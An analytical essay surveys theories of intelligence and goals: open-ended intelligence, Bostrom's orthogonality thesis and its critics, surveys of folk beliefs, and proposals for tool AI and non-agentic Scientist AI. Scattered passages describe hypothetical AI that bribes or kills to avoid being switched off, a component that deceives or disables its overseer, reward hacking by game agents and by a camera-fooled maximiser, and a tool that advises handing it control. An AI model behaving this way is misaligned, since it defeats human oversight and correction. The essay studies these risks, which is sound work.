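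Weinbaum and Veitas argued that it is absurd to try to avoid choosing a goal for an agent by giving it a universal one that includes all the others, because any series of actions that serves some goals will harm others. An agent needs a particular point of view before it can act intelligently, and they wanted to explain how it gets one.

Their explanation uses *individuation*, a concept they took from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Individuation is the process by which a distinct thing forms from parts that did not previously belong together. At first the parts interact more or less at random. Some happen to affect each other more than they affect the rest, and if those interactions become more frequent, a boundary forms around the group. Later the activities inside the boundary may sustain one another, as they do in a living cell. The group may also start to keep certain quantities,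 such as its temperature, within limits. Weinbaum and Veitas regard these quantities as values, and in their account individuation produces values and goals.

One of their examples is the price of a good in a large market. Buyers and sellers bargain separately and agree on different prices, but the prices converge as information spreads, even if nobody was trying to establish a common price. Their main example is evolution, which produces organisms that solve problems nobody could have stated before the organisms existed. They call this kind of process *open-ended intelligence*, and think evolution deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else does.

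Weinbaum and Veitas are wrong that the usual definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents. Legg and Hutter's formula includes every computable environment, and some of those contain agents that learn and respond. They are right that the formula does not cover how the agent or its goals form, but a definition may not need to. A biologist can define sight without explaining how eyes evolved, and Weinbaum and Veitas describe their concept as complementary to the usual one.

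The new concept is also extremely broad. Weinbaum and Veitas attribute at least a limited form of intelligence to galaxies, rivers and wars. This is far from ordinary use, so the concept does badly on Carnap's criterion of similarity. But the idea of forming problems is valuable even without the rest of the theory. A scientist who notices a question that nobody has asked seems to be showing intelligence, which a test made up of ready-made problems would not measure. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly suggests that working out which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence.

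### Goertzel's change of view

In a 2023 talk, Goertzel said that Weinbaum's work had made him reconsider his "previous fixation" on achieving complex goals in complex environments. He now thought a self-organising system may form a goal, pursue it for a while, and then drop it as another emerges. He said this matched his own life, since he often sets goals and then redefines or abandons them. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) quotes the talk at length.

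The earlier definition makes achieving goals the criterion for intelligence, while the later view treats it as one of the things an intelligent system does. Goertzel had already written in 2021 that no single number, or list of numbers, can measure intelligence in general, but that skill at achieving goals remains one measurable aspect of it. He also came to think that a crisp definition of intelligence is unnecessary. Hyperon, the AI system he and his colleagues are developing, is still meant to achieve complex goals, including ones it represents explicitly, as well as to be an open-ended intelligence.

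Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, paraphrases open-ended intelligence as a system's ability to maintain its individual existence and to transform itself beyond its current reality, in unpredictable situations and with limited resources. By this definition, a system could be excellent at collecting reward and still have little open-ended intelligence. Goertzel's example is a version of AIXI with finite resources, which could be built so that it is poor at both maintaining and transforming itself.

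This paraphrase looks like a definition based on two very general goals, surviving and growing. It also fits awkwardly with the 2015 paper, in which Weinbaum and Veitas rejected the view that preserving an identity is the basic value behind all intelligent activity. They thought falling apart can be as much a part of the process as holding together. Goertzel's version is easier to apply to an AI system, but it brings back some of what they had tried to remove.

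### The problem of measurement

A common complaint about open-ended intelligence is that nobody can measure it. Weinbaum and Veitas admitted that it was unclear whether individuation could be quantified in general, and they offered only a preliminary measure with two parts. One is *integration*, the sum of the information in each agent's state minus the information in the state of the whole group. If two agents each have two equally likely states, each agent's state carries one bit. When the agents are independent, the pair carries two bits and the integration is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. When they always match, the pair carries one bit and the integration is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

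The other part, *operational complexity*, is meant to reflect how many different behaviours the group has. Weinbaum and Veitas wanted a balance between the two, because agents that all do the same thing are well integrated but lack variety. They wrote that independent agents have the highest operational complexity, but the formula in their appendix gives such agents a complexity of zero, because it is based on the information that parts of the group share with the rest. They also did not specify how to combine the two parts. The measure is therefore not ready to be used to compare real systems.

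Later work has looked for signs of open-endedness that are easier to observe. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) uses a definition that requires continuous novelty and learnability. This is easier to test, and requiring learnability excludes random noise, which is always new but from which an observer can learn nothing. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) rejects scores on fixed benchmarks and proposes watching how a system changes when it meets problems it cannot solve with its present concepts. An open-ended system should turn its failed attempts into new concepts and purposes. Someone would still have to decide which concepts are really new, much as Lehman and Stanley had to decide how to describe a robot's behaviour.

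Open-ended intelligence may be real even if it is hard to measure. But without a measure, it is hard to check whether one system has more of it than another, or whether a new design has increased it. Weinbaum and Veitas also recognised that a process with unpredictable products is hard to use for any particular purpose.

### Motives without expected reward

Weinbaum and Veitas describe the origin of goals very abstractly. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, had already suggested a simpler mechanism in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009). He opposed the common assumption that an agent adopts a goal only because it expects a reward for achieving it, and argued that a motive can arise more like a reflex. A person blinks at a puff of air without weighing the benefits, and a mechanism inside an animal or machine could produce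 a new motive just as automatically in response to a situation. Other mechanisms would then choose between motives, make plans and act.

An engineer could give a robot the rule "when you see an object you have never touched, form the goal of touching it". When the robot sees a cup, it stores a description of itself touching the cup and plans a route. It has a represented goal, but it does not calculate or expect a reward. Evolution could favour such a mechanism in animals because exploring teaches them things that later prove useful, even though the animals do not explore for that reason.

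One can always invent a utility function that gives a high number to whatever a robot does. The objection that touching the cup must be rewarding for the robot therefore adds as little as saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, if the only evidence for the reward is the touching itself. Sloman's argument is convincing as a point about what is possible, but the robot example doesn't show how many human motives arise in this way.

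The writer Venkatesh Rao also rejected the idea that thinking is always a means to another end. In Contraptions' *Intelligence Reconsidered*, from 2017, he defined intelligence as "the ability to think interesting thoughts". Rao contrasted thinking to solve a problem, which stops when the problem is solved, with thinking for its own sake. An extreme case of the first kind is the sea squirt, which uses its brain to find a rock to settle on and then eats the brain. He called curiosity "an appetite rather than an objective", because a person can satisfy it only for a while. Rao thought that a mediocre thinker who enjoys thinking will probably do more of it than a brilliant one who wants to get it over with.

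That may well be true, but it is a better explanation of how much people think than of how well they think. By "interesting", Rao means enjoyable to think about, and he says that people do not have to be good at thinking to enjoy it. His definition could therefore rank a crank who enjoys thinking above an excellent engineer who is bored. It also keeps a role for reward, which Sloman's account does without, because pleasure is a kind of reward. An AI researcher could model Rao's thinker as an agent whose reward comes from inside it and not from the environment.

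Picbreeder is probably the best support for Rao's emphasis on interest. Its visitors picked images because they liked them, and their choices led to an image of a skull. Twenty runs that aimed for that image failed to reproduce it. However, the interest came from the people, since the program only supplied variations.

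## Whether an intelligent mind can have a trivial goal, from 2012

Rao valued thinking for its own sake, and by 2023 Goertzel thought that an intelligent system forms goals and later drops them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, of the University of Oxford, had argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a mind could be far more intelligent than any person and still pursue one dull goal for its whole existence. His examples were an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser became the standard example. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used the example of a machine that collects stamps.

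Bostrom called his claim the *orthogonality thesis*. Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, like the axes of a graph. He pictured intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and held that almost every point on the graph stands for an agent that could exist. By "intelligence" he meant instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that anyone could easily give a goal of their choice to a superintelligent machine, meaning one that far exceeds people in almost every field.

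The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn everything there is to know about goodness and still not care about it. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom described three ways in which the thesis could be true without it:

- Beliefs may sometimes motivate by themselves, but an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override them.
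- An agent could be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the particular beliefs that motivate by themselves.
- A very alien system might have nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and its builders might still be able to make it pursue any given goal.

### How much follows from the definition

Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't mention what the ends are, so nobody who accepts it can call a paperclip maximiser unintelligent just because of its goal. But the definition doesn't show that such a mind is possible. Similarly, the definition of a fast runner doesn't mention weight, yet nobody who weighs 300 kilograms can run 100 metres in ten seconds. Some goals might interfere with predicting and planning, and whether they do is a question of fact.

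The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also regards the thesis as a factual claim. He distinguishes two forms in *Orthogonality Thesis*. The weak form is that for any achievable goal, some possible agent pursues it very intelligently. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, and that it faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. No agent can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but only because that goal is contradictory.

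Yudkowsky supports the strong form with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, and they would keep growing food in the meantime. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions about which actions lead to more of them, so it should be able to answer them equally well.

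This is a good argument that planning for paperclips is no harder than planning for anything else. It is weaker evidence that a mind would go on wanting paperclips, because the people in the example want the money. Yudkowsky accepts that the thesis would be in doubt if only some goals could survive an agent's reflection on itself.

He also mentions a more general argument from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and any one of them could be a counterexample to the claim that no mind has a certain property. Yudkowsky calls this argument "exceptionally generic". It is a reason to be cautious about claims about all minds, but a large number of candidates does not guarantee that one of them has the property. For example, there are infinitely many whole numbers, but none of them is an even prime greater than 2.

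### Armstrong's defence

Stuart Armstrong, another Oxford researcher, defended the thesis in more detail in *General purpose intelligence* (2013). He began by admitting that it is false if taken literally. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He then argued that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

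Armstrong's first example was AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which he said works with any utility function it is given. AIXI needs impossible amounts of computation, so Armstrong imagined it designing a smaller agent that could exist in the real world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that this design project must fail for some goal, and that a rich human society with a million years to work on it would fail too. Armstrong thought these were extraordinarily strong claims.

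AIXI is a weaker example than it looks. Yudkowsky points out that agents of this type can care only about what reaches their senses, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to make one care about objects in the world. An AIXI rewarded for each paperclip it sees might get just as much reward by showing its camera a picture of paperclips as by making them. AIXI is therefore not a suitable design for the goal of making paperclips, but this doesn't refute the thesis, which requires only one suitable design for each goal.

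For AIs of roughly human ability, Armstrong relied partly on the range of human goals. If even one person has ever had a goal, however strange, a mind of human intelligence can have it. People also pursue a much wider range of instrumental goals than final ones. Someone with a gun to their head will fill in forms or push buttons with great care, and the threat does not make them less intelligent. Armstrong suggested building a similar threat into an AI. It would have a capable part whose only goal is to survive, and a simple part that measures progress and erases the capable part if there isn't enough.

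The combined system would make paperclips intelligently, but only the system as a whole would have paperclips as its final goal. The capable part would make them only as a means of staying alive. It would also have a reason to deceive or disable the simple part, so the design might not be stable.

Armstrong then considered two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligent machines that people build. *Convergence* is the claim that all such machines would end up with one of a few goals. *Incompleteness* is the much weaker claim that none of them could have certain goals. He argued that if convergence were true, designers with immoral goals would always fail to stop their machine from becoming moral, however hard they tried. He also quoted an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be "before it started feeding the hungry". These points make convergence look unlikely,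 but Armstrong admitted that they are less effective against incompleteness, which is all a critic needs to show that the thesis is not completely general.

### Is a paperclip maximiser stupid?

Many people respond that a mind devoted to paperclips or stamps would be stupid. They may mean that the goal is foolish, that a mind with such a goal would never become very intelligent, or that nothing it produced would be worth having. These complaints need different answers.

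Miles answered the complaint that the goal is foolish. He said actions are stupid only in relation to a goal. Going out into the snow without a coat is stupid for someone who wants to stay warm, but sensible for someone who has just left a sauna and wants to cool down. The same is true of instrumental goals. Looking for a pogo stick is a stupid way to get to a distant town, but may be a good way to have fun. But a final goal is not a means to anything, so there is nothing to measure it against. Miles concluded that final goals cannot be stupid. Collecting stamps seems stupid because it would be a poor way to get what people want, but the stamp collector doesn't want those things.

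Some philosophers think there is another standard. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain, except pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday, although he has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and knows that he will suffer when the day comes. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, and many people would agree. Bostrom took no position on whether it was irrational, and said only that the man could still be excellent at planning and prediction. This reply is safer than Miles's, since it works even if final goals can be irrational. Someone could reserve the word "intelligent" for minds with sensible goals, but a paperclip maximiser would be just as capable.

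The complaint that such a mind would never become very intelligent is more serious because it concerns what the mind could do. In one version, a mind interested only in paperclips would have no curiosity and would never study subjects such as electromagnetism. Yudkowsky replies that it would study electromagnetism if that led to more paperclips. The critic can see that research would help but assumes that the paperclip maximiser cannot, when a very intelligent one could. This seems right about research with a foreseeable use. But nobody can foresee the use of every discovery, as Lehman and Stanley's work on novelty search suggests, so the maximiser would need a general policy of exploring, which it could adopt as an instrumental goal.

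The philosopher Nick Land made a bolder version of this complaint. In a passage quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he describes the orthogonality thesis as the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it. Land rejects this claim and thinks the only real goals are those that intelligence itself requires, such as surviving, acquiring resources and thinking better. On his view, a mind that uses its intelligence to increase its intelligence will defeat one that uses it for anything else. He calls the drive to increase one's own intelligence the "will-to-think", and regards a refusal to question one's own goals as deliberate stupidity. He therefore considers the pursuit of intelligence the only non-trivial goal.

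A paperclip maximiser would have much the same reason to improve itself, because a more intelligent version could make more paperclips. It might spend centuries doing nothing but thinking and gathering resources, and during that time it would behave almost exactly like Land's ideal mind. Unlike Land's mind, it would have to check that each new version of itself still wanted paperclips. If that check took a lot of time or resources, Land's mind could outcompete it. This would be a reason to expect fewer paperclip maximisers in a competitive world, but it would not make them impossible, and a mind without rivals would not face this pressure. Land's ideal is also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at achieving goals, because a mind that pursued only intelligence would keep getting better at achieving goals but have no other goal to achieve.

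The remaining complaint, that the results would be worthless, is compatible with the thesis. Yudkowsky says the thesis implies nothing in favour of paperclips, and its defenders are usually worried because they think a universe full of paperclips would be a terrible waste. A paperclip maximiser might make interesting discoveries, but it would value them only as means to making paperclips and could delete them once they were no longer useful.

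### Jessica Taylor's intermediate position

In 2024, Jessica Taylor described a position between Bostrom's and Land's. In Bostrom's view, intelligence and values are orthogonal, so a mind can become more intelligent without any change in its values. Taylor called Land's view *diagonal* because it implies that values converge as intelligence increases. She called her own view *oblique* because it holds that becoming more intelligent tends to change a mind's values but does not fully determine what they become.

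One reason is that an agent has to express its values in concepts, and learning can show that the concepts were mistaken. Suppose an AI wants to preserve the "vital force" in animals and then discovers that there is no such thing. It cannot just keep its old goal. It might instead preserve metabolism, growth, or the animals' experiences, or it might give up on the project, and the discovery doesn't determine which it should choose. Another reason is that real minds may not divide neatly into beliefs and values. In a person, many habits of thought seem to mix both.

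Obliqueness is compatible with Yudkowsky's weak form, because a few possible minds could still have well-defined goals that no discovery disturbs, but it makes the strong form less plausible. Paperclips are easier to define than a vital force, but even a paperclip maximiser might eventually have to decide whether a simulated paperclip counts. Obliqueness seems a more realistic picture of how minds develop than either extreme, though it makes few definite predictions about which goals would change, or how much.

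### Whether reflection would change the goal

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examined an argument that AI could cause human extinction. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis. They asked why a superintelligent machine would not think about its final goals and give them up, as people sometimes do.

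Müller and Cannon thought that both premises were true but used "intelligence" in different senses. The machine in the premise about control has *general* intelligence, like a person's but greater. The thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal without questioning that goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine with general intelligence could question its goals, while one with only instrumental intelligence might never become uncontrollable. Existing programs play Go far better than any person but are no threat, because they deal only with the board.

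To become dangerous, a Go program would have to consider the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon imagined an improved program called AlphaGo+++, which realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off and that it could bribe or kill its opponents. They then listed thoughts it supposedly could not have, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They saw no good reason why a machine that can think of bribery and murder could not think of this too, and called the line between the two kinds of thought arbitrary.

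They considered four possible explanations of why a generally intelligent machine would keep a bad goal:

- It might be unable to reflect on its goals.
- It might be able to reflect on them but not do so.
- It might reflect on them but never revise them.
- It might revise them but not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon replied that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. They argued that all four explanations therefore conflict with what is known about humans, the one clear example of general intelligence.

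The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) went through the same four options in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agreed that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, since otherwise people would be better than it at something. He also agreed that it would act on any revised goal, because an AI's goal is simply what it acts to achieve. How often it would reflect was an open question. He disagreed about whether reflection would lead it to revise the goal.

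Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It still wants paperclips, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and almost always keeps its present goal. Yudkowsky makes the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he knows that people would die if he took it.

There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. The captor offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor threatens to destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. The maximiser works out that it will get more paperclips by giving up its goal, so it does.

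Häggström also answered the list of inaccessible thoughts. The Go program can consider whether some things are more important than winning, but it may not conclude that they are. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because it is better at rejecting false claims. If "more important" means "more useful for winning at Go", the claim that something is more important than winning is false, and an intelligent Go program will reject it.

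This part of the reply assumes that the program can judge importance only by its own goal, which Müller and Cannon doubt. Häggström conceded that his argument about paperclips was similarly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why the maximiser could not recognise that ecosystems were more valuable and switch to protecting them. Häggström had answered that in that case its final goal had never been just to make paperclips. That answer assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal.

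Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gave two possible answers to the point that people revise their final goals. The first is that people's real final goals are biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen. Nobody reasons their way out of these, so people would be no different from machines in this respect. The second is that an AI's goals may come from a process separate from its reasoning, which may not be true of people. The first answer is only partly convincing, because a hunger striker still feels hungry but acts on something else. The second is more promising, though it depends on how the AI is built.

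Häggström's argument is convincing for a mind that has a single, clear final goal and judges everything by it. Müller and Cannon's objection still applies to a mind more like a person's, with several conflicting goals and no settled way of ranking them. Reflection could change such a mind a great deal, though not necessarily for the better.

### What moral realism would change

*Moral realism*, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks about them, may seem to rule out the paperclip maximiser, since a superintelligent mind would presumably discover those truths. Dung replied that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not moral understanding. A superintelligent machine might understand ethics better than any philosopher, including why it is wrong to turn people into paperclips, but if paperclips are all it wants, it has no reason to act on this knowledge.

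Two further assumptions would close this gap. One is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truths. The other is a strong form of *moral internalism*, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Häggström called moral realism combined with these two assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He said that if it is true, most of his argument about the paperclip maximiser fails.

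Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the foundations of ethics, in which 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are especially likely to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximiser might be neither.

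Dung argued that even strong internalism would not help. Its defenders already have to explain *amoralists*, people who can say what is right and wrong and give excellent moral advice but feel no motivation to act on it. They usually say amoralists don't make genuine moral judgements, perhaps because amoralists use words like "ought" without really meaning them. They could say the same about a superintelligent machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone. Internalism would then affect how philosophers describe the machine without affecting what it does.

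This is a strong reply to internalism as most of its defenders understand it, as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A different claim is that understanding moral truth causes any mind to care about it. That would contradict the orthogonality thesis, and definitions can't settle whether it is true. Dung's amoralists are some evidence against this causal claim, but a believer could reply that no human amoralist understands ethics as well as a superintelligent mind would.

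Bostrom thought that the thesis might hold even if moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them. Full understanding might require some special faculty, and a mind could be superb at planning without it. This is possible, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because a defender could say that any highly intelligent mind that became moral had acquired an extra faculty that intelligence does not require.

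Objective morality might also turn out to be bad for people. Häggström mentions Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that maximising pleasure is morally right. A moral machine might then convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximise pleasure.

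Häggström concluded that uncertainty about the Tall Order reduces the risk from AI without removing it. For example, suppose someone thinks the Tall Order has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and that the risk of catastrophe is zero if it is true and 10 per cent if it is false. The overall risk is then 8 per cent. Häggström was sceptical about the Tall Order, so his estimate would fall less. He also described intermediate cases, based on a suggestion by Armstrong, in which reflection leads minds towards one of several stable goals, depending on where they start. Designers would then have to make sure that a machine started near a good goal.

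### Values as a condition of intelligence

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that separating goals from intelligence would make a mind less intelligent, whatever is true about morality. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids being poisoned without having to learn from experience. Its dislike of the taste is both a value and a kind of knowledge, because it amounts to an implicit prediction that the berry is harmful. Heylighen thinks that perception and reasoning evolved together with values in this way, so that "evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden".

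Values also help an animal decide what to ignore. A mind that tried to work out every consequence of every possible action would never finish. With 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the wider world is much less predictable. Philosophers and AI researchers call the problem of deciding what is relevant the *frame problem*, and Heylighen thinks that a large collection of partly conflicting values solves it. A mind that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would lose this filter. If it tried to remove every obstacle, it would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds. It would also have to consider how its solutions affect each other, since replacing wood with metal to stop the termites makes the rust worse.

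The frame problem is a good reason to doubt that any mind could calculate the effect of every action on the number of paperclips, but a mind with one final goal wouldn't necessarily have to try. Chess programs don't examine all 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves. AlphaZero learned which positions were promising by playing against itself, so its filter came entirely from the goal of winning. Heylighen would probably answer that such shortcuts are easier to find on a chessboard because it is a closed world. Even so, a paperclip maximiser could learn from experience that termites usually matter and sunspots usually don't. It would then have thousands of rules of thumb about what to seek and avoid, all of them instrumental. An intelligent mind probably needs many such evaluations, but Heylighen does not show that they have to be moral, or that they cannot all serve a single goal.

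His argument is more persuasive as an account of how existing minds came to have their values. It applies to language models, AI programs that learn to continue human text, because they absorb people's values along with their knowledge. Heylighen says there is zero probability that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would suggest using human flesh as raw material. That is too confident, since he also notes that such models may have read discussions of Bostrom's example. Still, his argument is a reason to think that building intelligent machines this way makes a trivial goal unlikely.

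The philosopher Peter Railton made a related suggestion in 2020, which Dung discusses. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths' moral deficits seem to go with other cognitive deficits, and proposes that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, an AI might acquire moral sensitivity by default as it became more capable, though Railton does not say that it must.

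### What people expect of intelligent machines

In nine experiments with about 3,900 participants in total, the psychologists Myers and Everett found that people without training in this debate expect intelligence and morality to go together (*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, 2026).

In the five main experiments, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. In one, 695 people read that Tom or OmegaAI had either extremely high or very low intelligence. They rated the intelligent versions as more moral. In another, 739 people read that a pill had greatly increased Tom's intelligence, or that a breakthrough in machine learning had done the same for OmegaAI. Ratings of morality rose for both, but more for the AI.

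These results could just mean that people expect an intelligent machine to know more about right and wrong, which defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept. Myers and Everett therefore ran further experiments that separated *moral competence*, such as understanding moral norms, from *moral motivation*, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

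In an experiment of this kind, 362 people gave ratings from 1 to 7 before and after the increase in intelligence. Ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for both Tom and OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI, although participants had read nothing suggesting that the goals of either had changed. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about two points, while trust in Tom hardly changed. In another experiment, 353 people each read about only one level of intelligence, and they too rated the more intelligent agents higher on both competence and motivation. Myers and Everett also asked another 365 people directly how the increase would change the agent. These people expected both to rise, competence more than motivation.

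In some experiments participants expected a more intelligent AI to be more dangerous, in others less dangerous, and in others there was no clear difference, so they did not simply assume that good traits go together. The main limitations are that nearly all the participants were British and that they rated invented characters after reading short descriptions. An earlier study found the opposite pattern, that superhuman intelligence made people with artificially enhanced brains seem less moral. Some participants may also have assumed that OmegaAI's developers had given it decent goals.

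The experiments test what people believe and cannot show whether those beliefs are correct. Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree more with human moral judgements. They attribute this mostly to deliberate safety training, and say that a capable model without it does not behave this way. This is a problem for Heylighen's view that language models will give ethical answers by default. It also means that people may be roughly right about current systems for a reason that could stop applying, for example if developers spend less on safety.

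### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds could exist, but people often treat it as a forecast. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three claims that go by this name. The weakest is that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will be unfriendly. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated in practice, so knowing how intelligent a machine is tells you nothing about its goals. When the essay's writer polled 16 people on what the thesis implies, 14 chose an option close to the strongest claim, although some may have understood the question differently.

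The arguments by Bostrom and Armstrong mostly support the modest claim. People sometimes move from there to the strongest claim by arguing that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligent machine is unlikely to have one of them. This would follow if someone picked the machine's goal at random. But most arrangements of bricks are not houses, and builders still produce houses because they choose where to put the bricks.

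The essay lists several reasons why intelligence and good goals might go together in practice. Almost all developers want their machines to be safe, and making them safe may be no harder than giving them other goals. The easiest way to build an intelligent machine may be to copy the human brain or imitate the way it evolved, which would give the machine some human motives. A machine may also be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring something like a sense of social responsibility. The essay does not estimate how likely these possibilities are.

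Dung gives some evidence on the other side, noting that engineers can train AI systems to become excellent at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Programs that learn to play video games sometimes discover that they can collect points for ever by moving in circles, and they become very good at this instead of playing the game as its designers intended. In these systems, skill and goal seem to vary independently. Dung uses "goal" loosely here, to mean a pattern in behaviour, so these goals are attributed and may not be represented. He also leaves open whether a pointless reward could produce a machine with skills as broad as a person's. If broad skills develop only under certain kinds of reward, the goals of very capable machines may be less varied than the thesis allows.

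A connection between intelligence and goals would not necessarily be good news. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like making paperclips, than one with human values. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only certain goals can remain stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself. Those goals might all be about the AI's own sensory input and exclude any concern for people.

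## Whether capable systems must have goals, 2012 to 2025

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent machine could have, and leaves open whether it must have any. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised that question in a 2012 review of the Singularity Institute, the research charity where Yudkowsky worked. He complained that the institute assumed a very capable AI would try to maximise a utility function.

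### Tool AI

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, used Google Maps as an example of an AI without a drive to pursue goals. Google Maps considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. It plans routes much better than he could, but it has no reason to trick him into accepting a route.

Karnofsky called Google Maps a *tool* and contrasted it with an *agent*. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data they have. The tool then displays and explains that action, while the agent carries it out. Practically all existing software kept the calculation separate from the execution, so a programmer could leave the execution out. He thought the same would probably be true of a general AI, though he was not highly confident.

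This proposal relies mainly on calculation, which still involves a represented goal. Google Maps stores a destination and uses it to choose a route, as the maze planner does. But the driver supplies the destination, can change it at any time, and does the driving. A tool AI would therefore have goals only in the sense that it works on whatever problem a person has just given it. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* calls such systems "planning Oracles", which seems a fair description of machines that mainly find plans.

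Karnofsky answered three objections:

- An AI that improves itself might have to be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, stop, and produce a better tool.
- A tool might do something dangerous to collect data. He replied that it would take its data as fixed, and could recommend collecting more and explain why.
- People racing for power might build agents anyway. He agreed that they might, but thought such people would also ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so the remedy was to stop them from launching one.

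A harder problem is that a person has to judge the plans. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for almost any task will use the available resources well, and that the AI is one of those resources. If someone asks a very capable tool how to run a company, the best answer may be "let me run it". The tool can give this answer without wanting power, just by correctly predicting what would work.

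### AI services

In 2019 the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler argued that people could get everything they want from superintelligent AI without building a single superintelligent agent. They could instead use a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task, such as translating documents or designing circuits, with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving without any one system improving itself.

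A service that designs a circuit has a goal, but its task is bounded. The task ends when the service delivers the design, and existing after that would not help it meet the goal. Connecting several services could create a longer-lasting goal. For example, a company might link a planning service, a purchasing service and a service that checks results, and leave them running with an instruction to increase sales. Each service would still do a bounded task, but an observer could reasonably attribute a lasting goal to the whole system.

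Drexler acknowledged this danger, writing of worries about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated", in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*. The essay adds that anyone who can build safe general AI could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent, whether or not the safe AI was made of tools. This problem applies equally to Drexler's proposal and every other one.

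### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made the most detailed proposal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a *Scientist AI* that would explain and predict but not act. A world model would generate theories about what causes the observed data and weight them by probability. An inference machine would then use the weighted theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

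Bengio and colleagues think an agent needs three things to be dangerous: intelligence, which they define as the ability to acquire and use knowledge; *affordances*, or ways of acting on the world; and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another when nothing in the evidence requires it. The Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence, very few affordances and no goal-directedness.

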